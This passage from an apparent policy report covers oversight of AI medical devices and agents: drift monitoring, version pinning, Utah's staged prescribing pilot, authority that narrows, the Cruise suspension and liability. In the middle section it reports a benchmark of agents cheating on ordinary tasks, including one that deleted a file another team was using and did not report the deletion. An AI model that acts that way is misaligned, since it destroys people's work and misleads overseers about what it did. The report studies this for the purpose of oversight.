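The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, likes the risk grid as a guide to evidence but doesn't want it to become a new classification system. It fears that a small difference in a device's position on the grid could greatly change how the device is regulated, so companies would design products to fit a favorable category instead of to address the risk. It also objects to presuming that tools for patients are riskier. An app that collects questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that recommends a change of medication today.

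The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test each device on the specific tasks it is supposed to perform. That approach is better for a device like UpDoc, but it requires a list of tasks. The FDA turned to the clinician model because open-ended systems have no such list.

The medical device lobby AdvaMed has long argued that the FDA's existing powers are enough. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology disagreed in its comments and asked the agency to update its pathways. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request about monitoring, warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The industry will have trouble defending that position on monitoring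 if it also wants less testing before sale.

Clinicians mostly worry about who answers for mistakes. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that healthcare provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. An American Medical Association brief, described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), instead gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities. Dividing responsibility is hard to avoid with a system like UpDoc, because the doctor writes the dosing rule, the company writes the software that applies it, and either could cause a wrong dose.

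Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of the patient group Generation Patient, looked beyond the paper and called for more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Patients already ask general chatbots medical questions, and strict rules for medical devices could lead more patients to use these chatbots, which have no approved envelope.

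## Monitoring, supplier updates and withdrawal after approval

An authority approves a product on evidence gathered before release, and that evidence can go out of date even if nobody complains. The maker therefore has to watch for drift and retest when a component changes, and the authority has to be able to narrow or withdraw its permission.

### How a control chart detects drift

A maker can monitor a product's inputs, its outputs or its errors. Errors are the most direct measure, but someone has to find out the right answers to count them.

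Suppose a clinician reviews 200 of a medical program's decisions every week. At approval, 4% of its decisions were wrong, so an ordinary week has about eight errors. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8. The program's maker plots each week's count on a control chart against a limit, conventionally three standard deviations above the average. Here the limit is 16.3, so 17 or more errors in a week raise an alarm.

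If the error rate rises to 6%, a typical week has 12 errors, which is still well below the limit. The chart then takes about 11 weeks on average to raise an alarm. Lowering the limit to 14 errors cuts this to about three weeks but causes far more false alarms.

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) does better by carrying small excesses forward from week to week. If xₜ is the number of errors in week t, the running total is

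Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10).

The 10 is halfway between the old average of 8 and the new one of 12. In a normal week the total usually falls back towards zero, but after the rise it tends to climb. If the next four weeks have 12, 13, 11 and 14 errors, the total goes to 2, 5, 6 and then 10. If the maker sets the alarm at 10, it sounds in the fourth week, although no single week came near 17.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 4% to 6% |
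|---|---|---|
| 17 or more errors in a week | 330 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 14 or more errors in a week | 32 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Running total of 10 or more | 400 weeks | 6 weeks |

If the program makes 10,000 decisions a week, the rise causes 200 extra errors weekly, so detecting it five weeks sooner prevents about 1,000 errors. False alarms also do harm, especially if the program has to stop during each investigation and patients go without it. The authority has good reason to set the alarm rule in the approval itself, because the maker bears most of the burden of false alarms and patients bear most of the harm from delay.

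These figures assume that the clinician knows immediately whether a decision was wrong. If the clinician instead had to wait 213 days for a diagnosis, the median for the Fibresolve patients, the six-week delay would become roughly 36 weeks.

Some outcomes are never observed. If a recruiting agent rejects a good candidate, the employer doesn't find out how well she would have done the job. The employer could interview a few rejected candidates chosen at random, which costs money but gives it some way to count mistaken rejections.

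Makers often monitor inputs and outputs because these are available immediately. A sudden fall in the share of applicants an agent shortlists is worth investigating, for example. But inputs can change harmlessly, as when a hospital starts serving a new suburb whose patients the program handles well. Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, for instance if a new disease causes the same cough and fever as an old one. For agents, makers can also count how often the monitor blocks a call or an employee overrides a decision. A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that employees have stopped checking its decisions.

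An alarm doesn't identify the cause. In a dynamic safety case, it at least points to the claim that has lost support.

### When the supplier replaces the model

A product built on a foundation model can change overnight without its maker doing anything. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the model, announced on September 2, was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. A product that always used the newest Flash model could have gone through all three releases in the time the CUSUM chart takes, on average, to detect one bad release.

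The usual protection is version pinning, in which the maker's software requests one specific, dated version of the model instead of whatever the supplier currently offers under a general name. This mostly just delays the change, because it works only until the supplier retires that version. Pinning also keeps the old version's faults, including any security flaw that the supplier has fixed in the new one.

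The notice clause in the supplier's contract determines how much time the maker has to respond when a model version is retired. If the supplier gives 90 days' notice, and the maker needs 30 days to test the replacement and 45 to fix any problems, 15 days remain for any review by the authority. That is too short for an ordinary 510(k) review, which took a median of 151 days in 2024. The maker would need a change control plan that covers replacing the model, a longer notice period or permission to suspend the product. A small maker may have no power to negotiate the contract terms. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect and control changes to a supplier's model.

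Pinning doesn't guarantee identical behavior either, because the supplier still controls the computers and software that run the model. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded its models' answers over the previous weeks. A maker can watch for such changes by sending the pinned model the same set of test questions every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

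When a replacement model arrives, the maker should retest the whole product, not just the model. It can then run the new version, with its outputs hidden, alongside the old one, and afterwards release it to a small share of users. The maker has to keep the old version available throughout so that it can switch back.

Published comparisons suggest how much an agent's behavior can change with the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

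| Model | Supplier | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The 62.8% figure comes from Faisal's report and the others from Gray Swan. OpenAI's two models cheated at nearly the same rate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so an authority can't treat the supplier's name as evidence about an untested model. A maker might well switch between the two Gemini models to save money or gain ability, but they belong to different generations, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a routine update.

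Small differences in the table are less reliable than large ones. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is equivalent to always cheating in nearly 14 more scenarios. These figures don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a particular product, because that depends on its tasks, instructions and tools.

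In the storage example, a monitor that blocked the deletion of other teams' files would have saved the file no matter which model the maker used. But the maker would still have to retest for false reports that a job is done.

### Widening authority in stages: Utah's prescribing pilot

An authority can also start with a narrow envelope and widen it as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first-time acne prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The list stays the same throughout the pilot, but supervision by physicians loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

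1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

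The company describes the sample as monthly, but Becker's reported a weekly check. A fault that appears just after a monthly check could go unseen for four weeks.

To reach the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. If each of the first 100 patients counts as one case, a system whose true agreement rate is only 90% has about a 6% chance of meeting the agreement target. A system with a true rate of 95% has about a 38% chance of missing it. The safety target is even less informative for rare harms. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event rule out only rates above about 3%, and 500 patients rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Accepting this uncertainty is sensible for acne because serious harm from topical treatments is rare.

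Sampling in the last stage would catch a common fault but could miss an uncommon one. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The review of side effects helps if patients report them.

The legal permission is also narrow. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, and any change to the company's proposal needs a document signed by all parties. The agreement is "a grant of regulatory mitigation only", meaning that the state relaxes certain rules without endorsing the product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't grant such an agreement alone, because the agency that regulates the profession also has to sign.

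An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggests that systems do not move through the stages automatically. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone. Counting each class separately is a good rule, since success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. But Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that a practitioner still authorized every request. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response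 to Board Concerns* (2026).

### Authority that can also narrow

ABC News reports conditions for moving Nolla's system up a stage, but none for moving it back down. Shajari's proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, treats movement in both directions as normal. The person or organization that delegates work to an agent sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Software then widens or narrows what the agent may do within that ceiling as the supporting evidence changes.

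An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. The software works out which safety claims the remaining evidence supports, and a policy converts those claims into permissions. More evidence can restore lost authority but can't raise it above the ceiling.

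Suppose the system in the acne pilot has reached the sampling stage when the supplier replaces the underlying model. The earlier agreement scores are still valid for the old model, but they do not apply to the new one. Under an envelope approval, physicians would go back to approving each prescription until new results justified less supervision. Under Utah's arrangement, someone at the company or the state would have to notice the change and decide what to do.

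Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, to catch orders approved before that authority was narrowed. If an order was approved under epoch 41 and the system has since moved to epoch 42, the software that submits orders rejects it, and the agent has to request approval again under the new limit.

The only evidence for the proposal comes from a prototype for a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In scripted scenarios, the prototype narrowed and restored the agent's authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. The tests do not show that the proposal prevents harmful behavior or works in medicine. The prototype also cannot respond to a change that nobody detects, so an unannounced model update would leave the agent's authority unchanged.

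Automatic narrowing seems easier to justify than automatic widening. Narrowing the envelope by mistake usually causes delay and extra work for people, though delay can be harmful in an emergency. Widening it by mistake lets the agent take actions for which there is too little evidence. An approving authority could reasonably let software narrow an envelope at any time but require a person to sign before it is widened, as Utah does.

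### Withdrawal: the Cruise suspension

California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how withdrawing approval can depend on information only the company has. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and leaving her with serious injuries.

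The taxi's exit response was to pull over, which is reasonable after most minor collisions. It was dangerous here because the software didn't detect that a person was under the car.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on October 24, effective immediately. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. The DMV found that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

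According to the DMV, Cruise met its officials the day after the crash and showed them video that ended when the taxi first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. For those ten days, the DMV was judging the safety of a fleet on public roads without knowing about the dragging.

Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that employees had intended officials to see what happened from the video and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm also found that internet problems had probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly. On either account, the regulator's knowledge depended on what a company employee chose to play and say in a meeting.

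The DMV had already taken a milder step that August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's taxis collided with a fire truck. Cruise agreed. After the October suspension, Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in the United States and recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

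California has since changed its rules. Under a state law that took effect on July 1, 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV. Companies must also give emergency workers a way to reach a person, and must keep their cars out of an area when officials ask.

The DMV proposed a wider rewrite of its regulations in April 2025. The proposal would require more frequent reports on system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. It would also add penalties short of suspension, such as limits on a fleet's size, its routes or the weather it may drive in. These penalties would give the DMV formal ways to narrow an envelope, whereas in August 2023 it relied on Cruise's cooperation.

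More frequent reports would not have solved the main problem if Cruise had written them the same way it handled the meeting. A more direct solution is to require companies to preserve the video and sensor records of every injury crash and send them to the regulator within a day or so. The regulator would need staff who can interpret them.

A taxi is simpler to withdraw than a product that people rely on every day, because its passengers can usually travel some other way. If the FDA withdrew an insulin app, each patient would need someone else to adjust their dose the next morning. Approval of such a product should include a plan for its removal.

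### Who answers for harm inside the envelope

A harmful action can comply with every condition of an approval. For example, the acne system might prescribe a permitted cream to a patient who has a bad reaction to it. Approval doesn't settle who should pay for the injury, which depends on the kind of approval and where the injury happened.

In the United States, a device maker's protection from injury claims depends partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Most AI devices use that route, so their makers can't rely on clearance alone to defeat a patient's claim.

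Utah's agreement with Nolla expressly bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Injured users keep their ordinary legal remedies, except under the rules that the agreement relaxes.

On November 24, 2026, Utah posted for comment a draft bill covering clinical systems that act before a clinician reviews their output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that, under the bill, anyone who controls such a system could face a malpractice claim, as a doctor could. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no pilot agreement could waive this liability.

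Under the draft, checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they have reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. If its rules applied to the acne pilot, responsibility would therefore shift after the 100th patient. Until then, physicians approve each prescription, and a physician who relied on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless the error was reasonably detectable. After that, the company would be liable as a health care provider. This is sensible because the company would take on liability when it gains the freedom to act without a physician's approval.

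How this applies to the supplier of the underlying model is less clear. The draft's definition of control could include a supplier that can disable the system, but a supplier that only sells access to a general-purpose model may not know that a clinic uses it. Nonalgorithmic raises a similar question about hospitals, since the text doesn't rule out treating a hospital that configures a system as one of its controllers.

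The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, if the update was within its control. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this may include the supplier of a foundation model. An injured person would still have to show that the product was defective, and the necessary records may exist only on the companies' servers.
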